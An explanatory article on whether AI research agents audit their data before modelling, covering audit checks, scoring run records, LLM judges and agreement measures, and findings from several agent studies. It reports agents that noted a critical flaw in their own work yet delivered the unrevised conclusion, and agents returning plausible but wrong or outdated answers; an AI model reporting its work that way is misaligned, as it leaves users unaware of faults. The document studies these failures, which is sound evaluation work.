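# Do AI research agents check their data before modelling without being told to?

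## What a data audit is and when it counts as unprompted

In a data audit, an analyst checks a dataset for faults before fitting a model to it. The analyst may now be an AI research agent, a system in which a language model writes and runs code to carry out a task. An agent given a table and a modelling task can audit the table first or go straight to modelling.

Suppose a table of 1,000 patients has an age column in which 40 unknown ages were entered as -999. If the other 960 ages average 45, the mean of the column is 3.24 years. Because -999 is a valid number, a model will train on the column without an error message. The harm depends on the model. In a linear regression, nearly all of the column's variation is the gap between -999 and the real ages, so the coefficient for age mostly reflects whether an age was recorded. A decision tree may be less affected, since a single split can separate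 the 40 rows from the rest.

Real datasets have this problem on a large scale. UK Biobank, a British health research database, stores answers such as "Do not know" as ordinary numbers, most often -1 and -3. *ITU-DESC* (2026), which presents a dementia risk score built on that database, warns that a gradient-boosting model (a sum of many small decision trees) may group these codes with real low answers, such as 0 for "No difficulty". The researchers blanked out 3,994,257 values in 1,336 variables before going further. They used the text description of each coding to decide which values to remove, because some negative numbers are real answers, such as -10 for "Less than a year".

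### The five checks

The basic audit has five parts. The right-hand column gives what each would turn up in the age column above.

| Check | Fault it should expose | Result for the -999 ages |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | Averages, spreads or extremes that make no sense, wrong units | A mean of 3.24 and a minimum of -999 |
| Missing values | Gaps in the data | Nothing, since no cell is blank |
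| Duplicates | Records that appear twice, and so count double or land in both training and test data | Nothing |
| Class balance | A category so rare that a model can ignore it | Nothing |
| Value ranges | Impossible values | 40 ages below zero |

*Data Smells in Public Datasets* (2022) explains that a check for missing values can miss them because the functions built into analysis tools look for a special null type and overlook numbers that stand in for "unknown". *Data Engineering for Data Analytics* (2020) calls such codes disguised missing values and argues that an analyst can find them only by understanding what the column measures. In one of its medical examples, a -1 was recognizable as a code because the test could not produce a negative result. *Expanding tidy data principles to facilitate missing data exploration* (2018) treats scanning for likely codes, such as "N/A" or -99, as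 a separate operation.

Even summary statistics reveal the errors only if the analyst picks the right ones. The 40 very low entries among the 1,000 ages shift the median only to about the 48th percentile of the real ages. An analyst who printed only medians would see a plausible figure and carry on.

Duplicates can also be hard to spot. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample database in which employee 103 appears once as "Jessica, Jones" and again as "Jessica J.", with a different email address. A search for repeated employee numbers would find this duplicate, but a search for identical rows would miss it. Both rows also list her salary as -65,000, which a range check should catch. Class balance is simpler to check but easy to forget. If 20 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, a model that predicts "healthy" for everybody is 98% accurate but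 useless, because it detects no cases. The checks also interact, since dropping every row with a missing value can make a rare class even rarer.

Some of what an audit finds is not an error. Bhadauria and colleagues list 35 types of problem in tabular data and separate errors, where the stored value doesn't match reality, from indicators such as outliers and bias, which need judgement. A low count of a rare disease, for instance, may be correct. Overeager checking can also damage valid data. *Reading the Data Back* (2026) gives a small constructed example in which a rule for removing suspected missing-value codes deletes a legitimate 100 from a column containing 0, 50 and 100, after which the column looks like a yes/no variable. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a false alarm, meaning a fault reported in data that does not contain it. Any fair score for auditing has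 to count false alarms, because otherwise an agent that flagged every column would get full marks.

An audit is narrower than exploratory data analysis (EDA), the open-ended examination of a dataset before or alongside formal analysis. Plotting age against blood pressure to get ideas for a model is EDA. The same plot is part of an audit if the analyst makes it to look for faults in the data.

### Agents, scaffolds and run records

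*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a data agent as a language-model system that does data science tasks by interacting with a data environment over many steps. The agent acts, observes the result and acts again until it delivers a final artifact, such as a set of predictions. The run record is the log of one attempt at a task and contains the agent's messages, code, tool calls and the outputs of those calls.

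The language model works within a scaffold, the program that supplies its standing instructions, tools and working loop. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely studied scaffold of the same name, which treats modelling as a search through possible Python scripts. At each step, AIDE prompts the language model to draft a new script, repair one that failed, or make a single change to one that works. It then runs the script and stores its validation score, and at the end it returns the script that scored best. A script that only printed summary statistics would have no validation score, so little in the loop prompts the model to write one.

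AIDE puts a short "data preview" into its prompts, with facts such as the number of rows and the column names. Jiang and colleagues concede that this is not a complete EDA pipeline. A list of column names would not expose the -999s, and the scaffold, rather than the agent, inspected the data.

To test whether an agent notices faults, an evaluator needs to know which faults the data contains. Evaluators therefore usually add a known error beforehand, called a planted fault. An agent catches the fault if it states it or correctly repairs it, though each study sets its own criterion. The choice matters because a script that routinely filters out ages below zero might remove 40 bad rows without the agent knowing they were there.

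### Degrees of prompting

Whether an audit is unprompted depends on everything the agent has read. In the simplest case, the agent is given a table and told only to predict which patients will return to hospital and to save the predictions in a file. If it then checks the patients' ages, that check is unprompted.

An audit does not count as unprompted if the agent was told to clean or explore the data, even if the instruction mentioned no particular fault. For example, MIDAS's *Exploratory Data Analysis with AI*, a guide for researchers, suggests asking an AI for the number of rows and columns, the data types, the missing values per column and "any obvious data quality issues". An agent that answers this request well has shown that it can audit data when told to.

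The strongest prompt is a hint that names the fault, such as telling the agent that unknown ages appear as -999. The rules in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) come close to this. They state that numeric codes for missing data remain numbers after the usual conversion, and instruct the model to mask any established code before testing for missing values. Because they name a type of fault without giving the value, they fall somewhere between a general instruction and a hint. A codebook that comes with the data is similarly hard to classify, since it may list -999 as "unknown" without any instruction to act on it.

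An audit is also prompted if the instruction to inspect the data comes from the scaffold rather than the task, since the language model receives the scaffold's standing instructions and the user's request together. *AgenticSciML* (2025) describes a scaffold in which one agent is instructed to examine the training data, including its outliers and distributions, before any modelling starts. A user could give that system a bare task and see a careful inspection every time, but none of those inspections would be unprompted. A rule in the agent's workflow can have the same effect. In the trials behind *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), pilot runs had shown agents settling on an approach too quickly, so the researchers barred them from writing their paper for the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. That rule concerned research ideas rather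 than faulty data, but a compulsory audit would work in much the same way.

Instructions can also tell an agent not to explore the data. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, studied AIDE and a related scaffold called ML-Master, mainly with the model GPT-5-mini, on nine prediction tasks with tabular data. They found that agents of this type are commonly told explicitly to avoid EDA when drafting, improving and debugging. They also had an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's runs, look for EDA in the ordinary runs, and it found that the agents never started any themselves. This result is hard to interpret because an agent that doesn't explore after being told not to has followed its instructions, and GPT-5-mini might behave quite differently in a scaffold whose instructions didn't mention EDA.

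An audit counts as unprompted only if neither the task text nor the scaffold asks for it or hints at a fault in the data. A study cannot show that it meets this standard unless it publishes its scaffold's instructions.

### Looking, finding and the final answer

A process measure scores what the agent did during the run, such as whether it computed the minimum age before fitting any model. A final-answer check scores only what the agent delivers, such as the accuracy of its predictions or their agreement with a reference.

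In the example with ages coded as -999, an agent can pass a final-answer check without auditing the data. Suppose the evaluator holds back some of the 1,000 rows as a test set. Those rows contain the same code, so a decision tree that separates -999 from the real ages may predict them well, even if the agent never looked at the column. If the task were to report the mean age, the check would catch the error, because the agent's answer would be 3.24 and the reference is 45. Process measures can also credit an agent wrongly, since it can print a table that shows -999, get credit for inspecting the data, and continue without addressing the problem.

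Another part of the study by Au and colleagues shows why the run record is useful alongside the scores. They inserted the results of a deliberately misleading EDA into the agents' context and compared the final scores with those of runs without it. The differences were inconsistent and statistically insignificant, which could mean either that the agents saw through the bad analysis or that they ignored it. The judge's labels suggest that they ignored it, since the agent in AIDE acknowledged the planted analysis in only 21% of cases and let it affect the choice of features in 5%.

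High scores on clean inputs don't show that an agent can handle corrupt ones either. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tested a GPT model in three scaffolds on 118 tasks. The success rate was between 92% and 99% when the tools returned correct results, and it fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when some results were corrupt. The faults were in tool outputs rather than datasets, so the drop may be a different size when the dataset itself is corrupt.

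Being able to find a fault is also different from tending to look for one. A competent model would probably point to the -999s if asked whether anything is wrong with the age column, but it might never open the column if asked only for predictions. The chance of an unprompted catch is roughly the chance that the agent looks, multiplied by the chance that it recognises the fault once it has looked. An agent that recognises 90% of such faults but looks in only 20% of its runs will catch 18% of them. Testing an agent by asking it to find faults estimates only the 90%, and may well overstate it, because the question suggests that there is something to find.

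In another example that uses a tool's response in place of a dataset, *AgentCheck* (2026) asked five agents for India's current population and gave them the 2011 census figure, with the year in a visible field. Two agents read the year and returned the latest figure. The other three gave the 2011 number as current, though it is hard to believe they couldn't read a date.

### What human analysts say they do

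The closest thing to a baseline for how often people audit their data without being told to is an interview study, *Goals, Process, and Challenges of Exploratory Data Analysis* (Wongsuphasawat, Liu and Heer, 2019). The researchers interviewed 18 professional analysts from universities and industry for 45 to 90 minutes each, and sorted their reasons for exploring data into two goals, profiling and discovery. Profiling means learning what the data contain and whether they are fit for the analysis. It is close to a data audit because it includes looking for missing data, extreme values and inconsistent types. Discovery means looking for new insights. All 18 analysts reported profiling in all of their analyses. Thirteen reported discovery, which happened reliably only in open-ended projects.

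The 18 out of 18 result is weak evidence of a norm because the sample nearly guaranteed it. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and accepted only people who did EDA at least once a month, so an analyst who habitually skipped it could not have taken part. They acknowledge possible sampling bias and say they did not set out to measure how often people perform each task.

A larger study, *Tasks and Visualizations Used for Data Profiling* (Ruddle, Cheshire and Fernstad, 2023), found similar results. It surveyed 53 analysts about a specific recent project and interviewed 24 of them. Every respondent reported at least one check for completeness and one for correctness, most commonly for duplicates, missing values and missing records. Practice otherwise varied widely, with one respondent ticking five of the 38 listed profiling tasks and another ticking all of them. One interviewee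 had found a problem much like the -999 one, where certain sensors had recorded a default value that produced big spikes in a histogram.

Both studies rely on what people say they do, without observing them at work, and a checklist of 38 good practices is itself a kind of prompt. People can also miss things when they do inspect data, as in the experiment where they overlooked a gorilla drawn in it. The 18 out of 18 result is best read as evidence of what experienced analysts consider normal practice, and it is not comparable with a rate counted from agents' run records.

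## How to tell from a run record whether an agent audited its data

To count how often agents audit their data, a scorer has to decide which lines of a run record are checks. A simple procedure has four steps:

1. Find the first model fit, meaning the first time the agent trains a model on the task's data.
2. List every earlier action that inspects the data.
3. Assign each of those actions to one of the five checks: summary statistics, missing values, duplicates, class balance or value ranges. Leave out actions that belong to none of them, such as printing the column names.
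4. Divide the number of different checks the agent made by the number that apply to the dataset. The result is the run's coverage.

Class balance doesn't apply when the task is to predict a quantity such as blood pressure, so full coverage on those tasks requires only four checks. Repeating a check doesn't raise the score.

The first model fit is hard to find in a run record because agents often try out models before they write a modelling script. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, labelled the steps of 2,944 runs in which GPT-6-Luna studied the effect of a minimum wage on fast-food jobs. In 97.9% of the runs, the agent ran an analysis before it had written any script file. A scorer who searched only the saved scripts would place the first fit too late and give the agent credit for checks it made after seeing some results.

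Borderline cases need a rule before scoring starts. The `describe()` function in pandas, the standard Python library for tables, prints the average, spread, minimum and maximum of each column. The example below counts it as summary statistics only, and a value-range check requires the agent to compare values with a limit, for instance by counting ages below zero. Another scorer could reasonably credit `describe()` with both, which would add 20 percentage points to the coverage of many runs. Scorers also need to decide how many columns a check must include. Under the simple procedure, an agent that looks at the range of one column out of 40 gets full credit for value ranges, so a stricter scorer would compute coverage column by column.

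### From running a check to reporting a fault

Coverage ignores what came of each check. For a known fault, a scorer can separate five levels:

1. The agent ran a check that could expose the fault.
2. The output showed the fault.
3. The agent remarked on it.
4. The agent acted on it, for example by treating the -999s as missing.
5. The agent reported it to the user.

Here is an invented run on the 1,000-patient table with the 40 ages of -999. The task is to predict which patients will return to hospital.

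| Step | Action | Result | How it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prints the first five rows | Five plausible ages | Not one of the five checks |
| 2 | Counts missing values | 0 in every column | Missing values |
| 3 | Runs `describe()` | Age has a mean of 3.24 and a minimum of -999 | Summary statistics |
| 4 | Writes that there are no missing values and the data are ready | | No remark on the fault |
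| 5 | Trains a decision tree | A validation score | First model fit |
| 6 | Counts the patients in each outcome class | 130 returned, 870 did not | Too late to count |
| 7 | Delivers the predictions and a short report | | No mention of the fault |

Coverage is two checks out of five, or 40%. The run reaches only the second level, because -999 appeared in the output and the agent continued without responding to it. The count of 0 in step 2 is correct, but it seems to have given the agent false reassurance. Step 1 was unlikely to help, because if the 40 bad ages are scattered at random, the first five rows have about an 82% chance of containing none of them.

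It's best to score each level separately, because an agent can reach a later one without the earlier ones. A script that routinely drops negative ages reaches the fourth level even if the agent never saw the -999s. An agent can also notice a problem and not act on it. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 research tasks and had an LLM judge examine all 800 runs. In 82.5% of them, the judge found that the agent had identified a critical flaw in its own work, written it down, and then reported the unrevised conclusion. Those flaws were in the research as a whole rather than planted in a dataset, but counting remarks as catches would have given these agents very generous scores.

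The last level matters because the user usually sees only the final output. An agent that replaces the -999s with the average age without saying so has made a defensible repair, but the user doesn't know that 4% of the ages are guesses. When the repair is missing or wrong, the output shows little sign of it. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 zero-scoring runs of the data-science agent DS-STAR across three benchmarks and found that 405 (69.8%) had returned a normal-looking but incorrect answer.

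### Faults that the five checks miss

An agent can score 100% for coverage and still miss a fault, because some faults leave all five checks looking normal.

| Fault | Which of the five checks exposes it | What would expose it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Blank cells | Missing values | |
| Unknown ages stored as -999 | Summary statistics, value ranges | |
| Some heights in metres, the rest in centimetres | Summary statistics, value ranges | |
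| The same row entered twice | Duplicates | |
| Only 20 of 1,000 patients have the disease | Class balance | |
| One patient entered twice with different spellings | None, if the check looks for identical rows | Matching on date of birth or a similar field |
| Ten "yes" labels changed to "no" and ten "no" labels changed to "yes" | None, since the totals stay the same | Comparing a sample of labels with the original records |
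| The same patients in the training file and the test file | None, if the agent checks each file alone | Searching for rows that the two files share |
| Ages swapped between patients | None, since the column's values stay the same | Comparing columns, which may turn up a retired six-year-old |

Rows shared between the training and test data are especially a problem for an evaluator who relies on the final score. A model can memorise those patients during training and then predict their outcomes correctly in the test, which raises the score.

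Other faults appear only after the agent has started work. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task with three files of 8,760 hourly measurements each. The files had no header row, so pandas used the first row of measurements as column names, and the merge then produced a table 260 times too long. Nothing raised an error. The system detected the problem only because its scaffold had a rule to flag any table that grows more than fivefold. An agent that had audited the three original files would have found nothing wrong, so a scorer should also note whether the agent repeated its checks on the merged table.

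### Labelling the actions

The easiest way to label a run is to search its code for function names, such as `isnull` for missing values and `duplicated` for repeated rows. A search is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it misses checks written in an unexpected form, such as a line that selects all rows with an age below zero. It also counts functions that the agent defined but never called. The first model fit can be hard to identify too, because in scikit-learn, a common Python modelling library, `fit` both trains models and prepares tools that only rescale columns or fill in blanks.

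Published classifiers of this type target coding agents, and they would transfer badly to data audits. *HarnessBridge* (2026) sorts commands into ten categories by their text alone, so it could show that `describe()` ran but not that its output contained -999. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which studies legal agents, sorts shell commands by their first word, so `head` and `grep` count as reading while `python` counts as running a tool. An audit written in Python would therefore be grouped with model training. *Parthenon Law* also warns against comparing raw counts between the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, because Codex logs many small commands and Claude Code logs fewer, larger ones. Coverage avoids part of that problem by counting kinds of check instead of actions. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) includes an "unknown" category, which is a sensible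 safeguard because a large share of unknowns is a sign that the patterns don't fit the code.

An LLM judge can recognise a check in whatever form the agent wrote it. Its main weakness is that it may credit a claim such as "I have checked the data" when no command supports it. The wording of the judge's instructions matters a good deal. The judge in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) must classify each action by its purpose, regardless of which program appears first in it. It must also cite the command that decides the classification and give its reason before its label. *CocoaBench* (2026) asks its judge for only category codes, without reasoning, and tells it to include partial matches. That may suit a broad survey of failures, but in a study of audits it would probably inflate coverage.

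Human coders can follow a long run and tell a real check from an incidental one, but they are slow. The 800 runs in the study by Fei and colleagues averaged 92 steps, or about 73,000 tool calls in total, and the researchers had people label only 50 runs. Coders also disagree about vague categories. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) had four experts label runs on four dimensions, and on one of them their agreement was only 0.398, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters sorted 30 cases into seven categories and disagreed on one case, which the paper attributes to definitions based on concrete, observable behaviour. An example of such a definition is "the agent printed the number of missing values in each column", as opposed to "the agent understood the data".

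### Measuring agreement

The share of runs on which two labellers agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 runs for whether the agent checked for missing values. Both say yes to 85 runs and both say no to 5, so they agree on 90%. Each says yes to 90 runs in total. Two people who said yes that often at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of runs. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the same 90 agreements had been split evenly between yes and no, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

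*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that one of its LLM judges agreed with a human on 77 of 100 runs, but kappa was only 0.142. The human had passed 90 of the runs, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 90. Labels for data audits could easily be this lopsided, for example if nearly every agent counts missing values and hardly any look for duplicates. A study should therefore give kappa for each check separately.

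A judge's accuracy also depends on what it can see. Fei and colleagues compared two LLM judges with human experts on 50 runs. The first read only the transcript, in a single call, and reached a kappa of 0.53. The second was an agent that could open the logs, code and data files, and it reached 0.75. For every 100 failures the experts had marked, the first judge found about 64 and added 27 that the experts hadn't marked. The second found 81 and added 14. The experts' agreement with each other reached 0.85, but only in the fifth round of labelling, after they had revised the categories between rounds. Agreement on fresh runs might be lower.

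### What the record leaves out

Agents often put several operations in one script, but many labelling schemes allow only one label per action. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, uses a model that labels a call by its "primary intent" when the call does several things. Under that rule, a 200-line script that counts missing values, removes duplicates and trains a model would probably be labelled as modelling, and neither check would be counted. Asking five yes-or-no questions about every action, one for each check, avoids this problem.

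Timing is also a problem in long scripts. If a script runs `describe()` on line 10 and trains a model on line 50, the check comes first in the code, but the agent reads both outputs together once the script has finished, so the check can't have influenced that first model. A check could have influenced it if, for example, line 11 stopped the script whenever an age was below zero.

 A test of that kind takes effect before any training starts, whether or not the agent reads the output.

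Cut-off output can hide a fault from the agent, the judge or both. When a table has many columns, pandas by default replaces the middle ones with dots, so the agent may run `describe()` and never see the row or column that contains -999. That run reaches the first level but not the second. Sometimes the agent sees the full output but the judge gets a shortened copy. *CocoaBench* cuts most outputs to 600 characters before its judge reads them, which for a wide table could remove the number that reveals the fault. Scorers therefore need the output exactly as the agent received it.

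Unlogged reasoning mainly affects the third level. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that the GPT models they used return only summaries of their reasoning, so their count of steps in which agents compared results is a lower bound. Counts of remarks about faults are lower bounds for the same reason. An agent may have noticed the -999s and decided that a decision tree could handle them, but the record might not show it. Comparing remark rates between two models is fair only if both log their reasoning to the same extent.

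### Why clean copies are needed

Suppose an agent warns of impossible ages in 45 of 50 runs on the table with the -999 ages, a catch rate of 90%. If it gives the same warning in 40 of 50 runs on a clean copy of the table, most of the 45 warnings have little to do with the fault. This is detectable only by comparing the two sets of runs.

The clean copy should differ from the faulty version only in the fault. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses this design for everyday app tasks, such as changing a password. Each task comes in six variants with identical instructions: one unchanged, four with one hazard each, and one with all four hazards. For datasets, the equivalent would be a clean table, one version for each planted fault, and one with all the faults.

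Clean tables should also contain correct values that look wrong, such as a patient aged 104. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (2026) adds valid cases that could plausibly be errors alongside its injected errors, to measure whether cleaning agents leave good data alone. The study also ran its agents on the original, unmodified datasets, but treats those results as descriptive only, because nobody had established which of the original values were correct. This difficulty is common, and if an evaluator overlooks a real fault in a supposedly clean table, an agent that finds it will be marked as raising a false alarm.

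*Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) starts from clean versions of ten well-known datasets and corrupts 10%, 20% or 30% of the cells. The errors include typos, swapped cells, explicit missing values, and implicit missing values, the type that includes -999. Even 10% is far more corruption than 40 bad values in a single column, so success on these datasets may not carry over to subtler faults.

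Labellers also need controls. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) mixed 10 successful runs with 30 failed ones and asked a human and Claude Opus 5.5 to find the mistake in each. The human flagged a mistake in one of the successful runs, and Claude flagged none. They did less well on the failed runs, where they agreed on the exact step in only 15 of 30.

Automatic rules can detect every defective run in a test because of how the defects were planted. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested such rules on agents that extract values from datasheets. The rules flagged all 50 runs with planted defects and none of 207 ordinary results. The lack of flags on ordinary results is good evidence that the rules raise few false alarms. But the perfect detection rate was close to guaranteed, as the paper acknowledges, because the researchers planted the defects by removing the tools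 whose use the rules look for.

### How published evaluations score process

Benchmarks for data-science agents have mostly scored the final answer. *DSAEval* (2026) lists nine earlier benchmarks and classifies them all as using unit tests, matches against a reference, metric comparisons or multiple-choice questions. *DSAgentBench* (2026), which tests whole workflows in real computer environments, also scores final outputs.

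*DSAEval* gives 60% of the marks to process. For each of its 641 problems, LLM judges use the agent's notebook and final report to score reasoning (30%), code (30%) and result (40%). To test the judges, three doctoral candidates scored all 641 attempts by one model, Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers dropped one of three candidate LLM judges for poor agreement and averaged the other two. The averaged scores correlated with the human ones at 0.77 for reasoning, 0.76 for code and 0.89 for result, although the typical gap in points between them was slightly smaller for reasoning and code. The process scores reward suitable methods and complete, working code, but not specifically the search for faults in the data, so an agent could score well on process without making any of the five checks.

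*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) splits the conversion of neuroscience datasets into small subtasks, such as loading the data and building each variable, and rates the agents' work on each from "incorrect" to "better" than the reference. The agents managed most subtasks but struggled to complete a whole conversion without an error. The ratings measure how well the agent did each subtask, not whether it checked its inputs.

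*Walk Before You Run* (Yuan, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) scores exploration directly, but from a document instead of the run record. The system under test describes the tables, columns, relationships and profiling signals in a structured document, which the evaluators grade. Strong models missed important structure even in spreadsheets they had read. Because the evaluation requires this document, all of the exploration is prompted.

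The labelling by Gunsilius and colleagues comes closest to the procedure above. GPT-6-Luna annotators labelled every step with one of eight purposes, including "inspect data" and "estimate or evaluate", and the researchers divided each run into ten equal parts to see when each purpose occurred. In the first tenth, 94% of the agents inspected the data at least once. The researchers note that their prompt partly encouraged this, so the figure isn't a rate of unprompted inspection. It isn't a rate of auditing either, because "inspect data" includes reading the codebook or looking up variable names as well as counting missing values. Measuring coverage in these runs would require labelling them again, with the five checks in place of "inspect data".

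## How often agents inspect data in recorded runs

Two 2026 studies labelled agents' actions in run records and got nearly opposite results. Au and colleagues found that agents in AIDE and ML-Master never explored their data in ordinary runs, while Gunsilius and colleagues found that nearly every agent began by inspecting the data. The two set-ups differ in almost every way that could affect the results.

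| | AIDE and ML-Master runs | Minimum-wage runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5-mini | GPT-6-Luna |
| Scaffold | AIDE and ML-Master | Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent |
| Task | Get the best prediction score on each of nine tables | Estimate how a minimum-wage rise affected fast-food jobs |
| Instruction on exploring | Avoid EDA | Explore several defensible analyses |
| What the labeller looked for | EDA that affected the choice of features or the data split | Any reading of the codebook or the data |
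| Result | None in any ordinary run | At least one inspection in the first tenth of 94% of runs |

Because of these instructions and labels, neither figure is a rate of unprompted auditing.

### Why the count was zero in AIDE and ML-Master

Au and colleagues took their nine tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests. In the main experiments, they ran each scaffold ten times per task, with two hours of computing time per run. When prompts tell the agent to avoid exploratory data analysis (EDA), a count of zero shows that the scaffolds suppressed exploration, but it is weak evidence of what GPT-5-mini would choose to do.

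ML-Master's search rule also discourages data exploration. A script earns a positive reward only if it runs without a bug and beats the best validation score so far. Every other script earns a negative reward. That would include a script that only examined the data, so the search would tend to move away from it.

Even if an agent did learn something about the data, the rest of the run might not benefit. Both scaffolds develop many versions of a script in separate branches, and Au and colleagues found that the details of an error in one branch don't reach the others. In AIDE, 46% of steps hit a bug that had already occurred in the same run. Similarly, an agent that worked out what -999 means in one branch might well have to work it out again in the next.

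The paper is inconsistent about what the agents did. According to its abstract, they analyse data, imitating the people whose data they learned from, but don't use the analysis in later decisions. According to the appendix, they conducted no EDA in any baseline run of either scaffold. The wording of the judge's instructions may explain the difference. The judge, a version of GPT-5, had to look for EDA that changed which features the agent used or how it divided the data for training and testing. An agent that counted missing values, found none and carried on would fit the abstract's description, but the judge could reasonably report no EDA.

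This wording is a serious problem for data audits. Most checks on a sound table find no problems and lead to no changes, so a judge that counts only checks with consequences will miss most of them.

Two AIDE scripts printed in the appendix, both for a task on predicting wine quality, show how hard the labelling can be. The first comes from an ordinary run. It loads the files, takes the lowest and highest quality grades to set limits for rounding, and trains a model, without making any of the five checks. The second comes from a run in which the researchers had added a debugging aid. It contains three operations that resemble checks:

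- It tests whether all the values in a column are above zero, to decide whether to add a logarithm of that column.
- It computes the variance of each column, to pick five columns to multiply together.
- It counts the wines in each quality grade, to decide how to split the data for validation.

A search for function names might count this script as checking value ranges, summary statistics and class balance, but the script prints none of these results. If a column contained -999, the script would skip the logarithm for that column and continue without a message. The script was also step 38 of its run, and the agent had very probably trained other models by then. If so, the rule that counts only operations before the first model fit would exclude all three. The class count does affect the split, though, so the answer to the judge's question could well have been yes.

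### The test with a misleading analysis

Au and colleagues inserted their misleading analysis because they suspected that the agents would make poor use of EDA even without the instruction to avoid it. In AIDE, they added the analysis to the prompts for drafting, debugging and improving scripts, formatted as a note from an earlier step. In ML-Master, they put it in the file that supplies the data preview.

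The example printed in the paper begins by stating that the agent will explore the data. It then reports that the target column is 87.93% zeros and 12.06% ones, that several pairs of columns are strongly correlated, and that the `duration` column has the strongest positive correlation with the target. The researchers reasoned that an agent relying on such an analysis would pick worse features and score lower.

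The scores didn't fall consistently. For AIDE, the averages with and without the misleading analysis were within 0.02 of each other on eight of the nine tasks, counting only runs that produced a valid score. On the ninth, wine quality, the average fell from 0.383 to exactly 0. The researchers don't explain this zero, but they score failed runs as 0 elsewhere in the same table, so every run on that task might have failed.

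ML-Master did better with the misleading analysis on eight of the nine tasks. Its average on one of them, a satellite-navigation task, rose from 0.776 to 0.964. If the misleading analysis had no effect and the tasks were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. It's hard to see how a bad analysis could have helped, so differences between the two batches of runs seem a more likely cause.

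The researchers concluded that the text made no significant difference. That is fair for AIDE, apart from the zero, but the test could have detected only large effects. The published averages imply that on two of the tasks, only a fifth of AIDE's baseline runs produced a valid score.

The run records give more direct evidence. The judge found that AIDE acknowledged the text in 21% of cases and that the text affected its choice of features in 5%. If both figures refer to the same set of runs, AIDE acted on the text in about a quarter of the cases where it mentioned it. The paper doesn't give equivalent figures for ML-Master or say how many runs the percentages cover. The judge also had to decide whether the text had caused behaviour that would not otherwise have occurred, but a single run can't show what would have happened without the text.

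Ignoring a bad analysis may be good judgement. The paper's example text recommends nothing harmful, and an agent that believed it would learn only that ones are rare and that `duration` is useful. The paper doesn't say whether each task had its own version of the text. A table of wine measurements has no `duration` column, and any agent that received correlations for columns missing from its table was right to disregard them.

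However, AIDE's agent didn't mention exploratory data analysis (EDA) at all in 79% of cases. If it had considered EDA and rejected it, it would probably have said so at least some of the time, so it seems more likely to have overlooked it. The agent may also have been following its instruction to avoid EDA. The paper describes no runs without that instruction, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

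A second set of runs with an accurate analysis would have helped to settle whether the agents rejected the misleading one or simply ignored it. An agent with good judgement would use the accurate analysis, while an inattentive agent would ignore that too. To test data checking, the accurate analysis could state that the age column has a minimum of -999, and a scorer could see whether the agent's next script dealt with it. Without this comparison, the 5% figure shows that the agents seldom used the analysis they were given, but not that they would have overlooked a real fault.

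### Why nearly every minimum-wage run began with an inspection

Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna data from a well-known 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They ran the agent once on all 410 restaurants and then 3,000 more times, each time on a random sample of 150.

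Data inspection accounted for 85% of all the steps agents took in the first tenth of their runs. The 6% of agents that hadn't inspected anything by then had spent that time setting up their software.

The agents inspected the data partly because they had to find out what it contained. An agent in Codex starts with a folder of files, and it can't estimate anything until it learns that `empft2` is the number of full-time employees at the second survey. AIDE's data preview supplies column names in advance, so its agent can write a working script without opening the table. The same model, with the same tendency to look for faults, could therefore inspect data often in Codex and rarely in AIDE.

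The task text also asked the agent to explore several defensible analyses and to lead with the most statistically compelling finding. It did not ask the agent to check the data's quality, so an agent that counted duplicate restaurants would have gone beyond its instructions. The labels don't show how many agents did this.

Almost all agents (97.9%) ran an analysis before writing a script, where "analysis" means work that produces substantive results, such as a regression. The figure is therefore evidence that agents saw results early and left little time for checks beforehand, not that they audited their data.

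The study contains some incidental evidence that agents notice faults in data without being told to check. In early trials, the researchers gave agents a random subset of a dataset with a codebook that described the full dataset, including details such as the sample size. The agents noticed the mismatch and spent part of their runs trying to reconcile the two. This disrupted the experiment, so the researchers began editing the numbers in the codebook to match each subset. They don't report how many agents noticed, so we can't calculate a rate to compare with other studies.

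In another part of the study, which used survey data on immigration and welfare, the agents received data for 16 of 46 countries. Nothing in their logs indicated that they noticed the others were missing. A missing country is harder to detect than a wrong sample size, because nothing in the remaining rows looks odd.

The immigration data also contained a real fault. Gunsilius and colleagues found it while repeating an experiment by Miao and colleagues, in which agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas analysed the same survey. The published data file assigned some respondents to the wrong country and had mismatched outcome columns, probably because somebody had merged the tables incorrectly. Gunsilius and colleagues rebuilt the file and ran agents on both versions.

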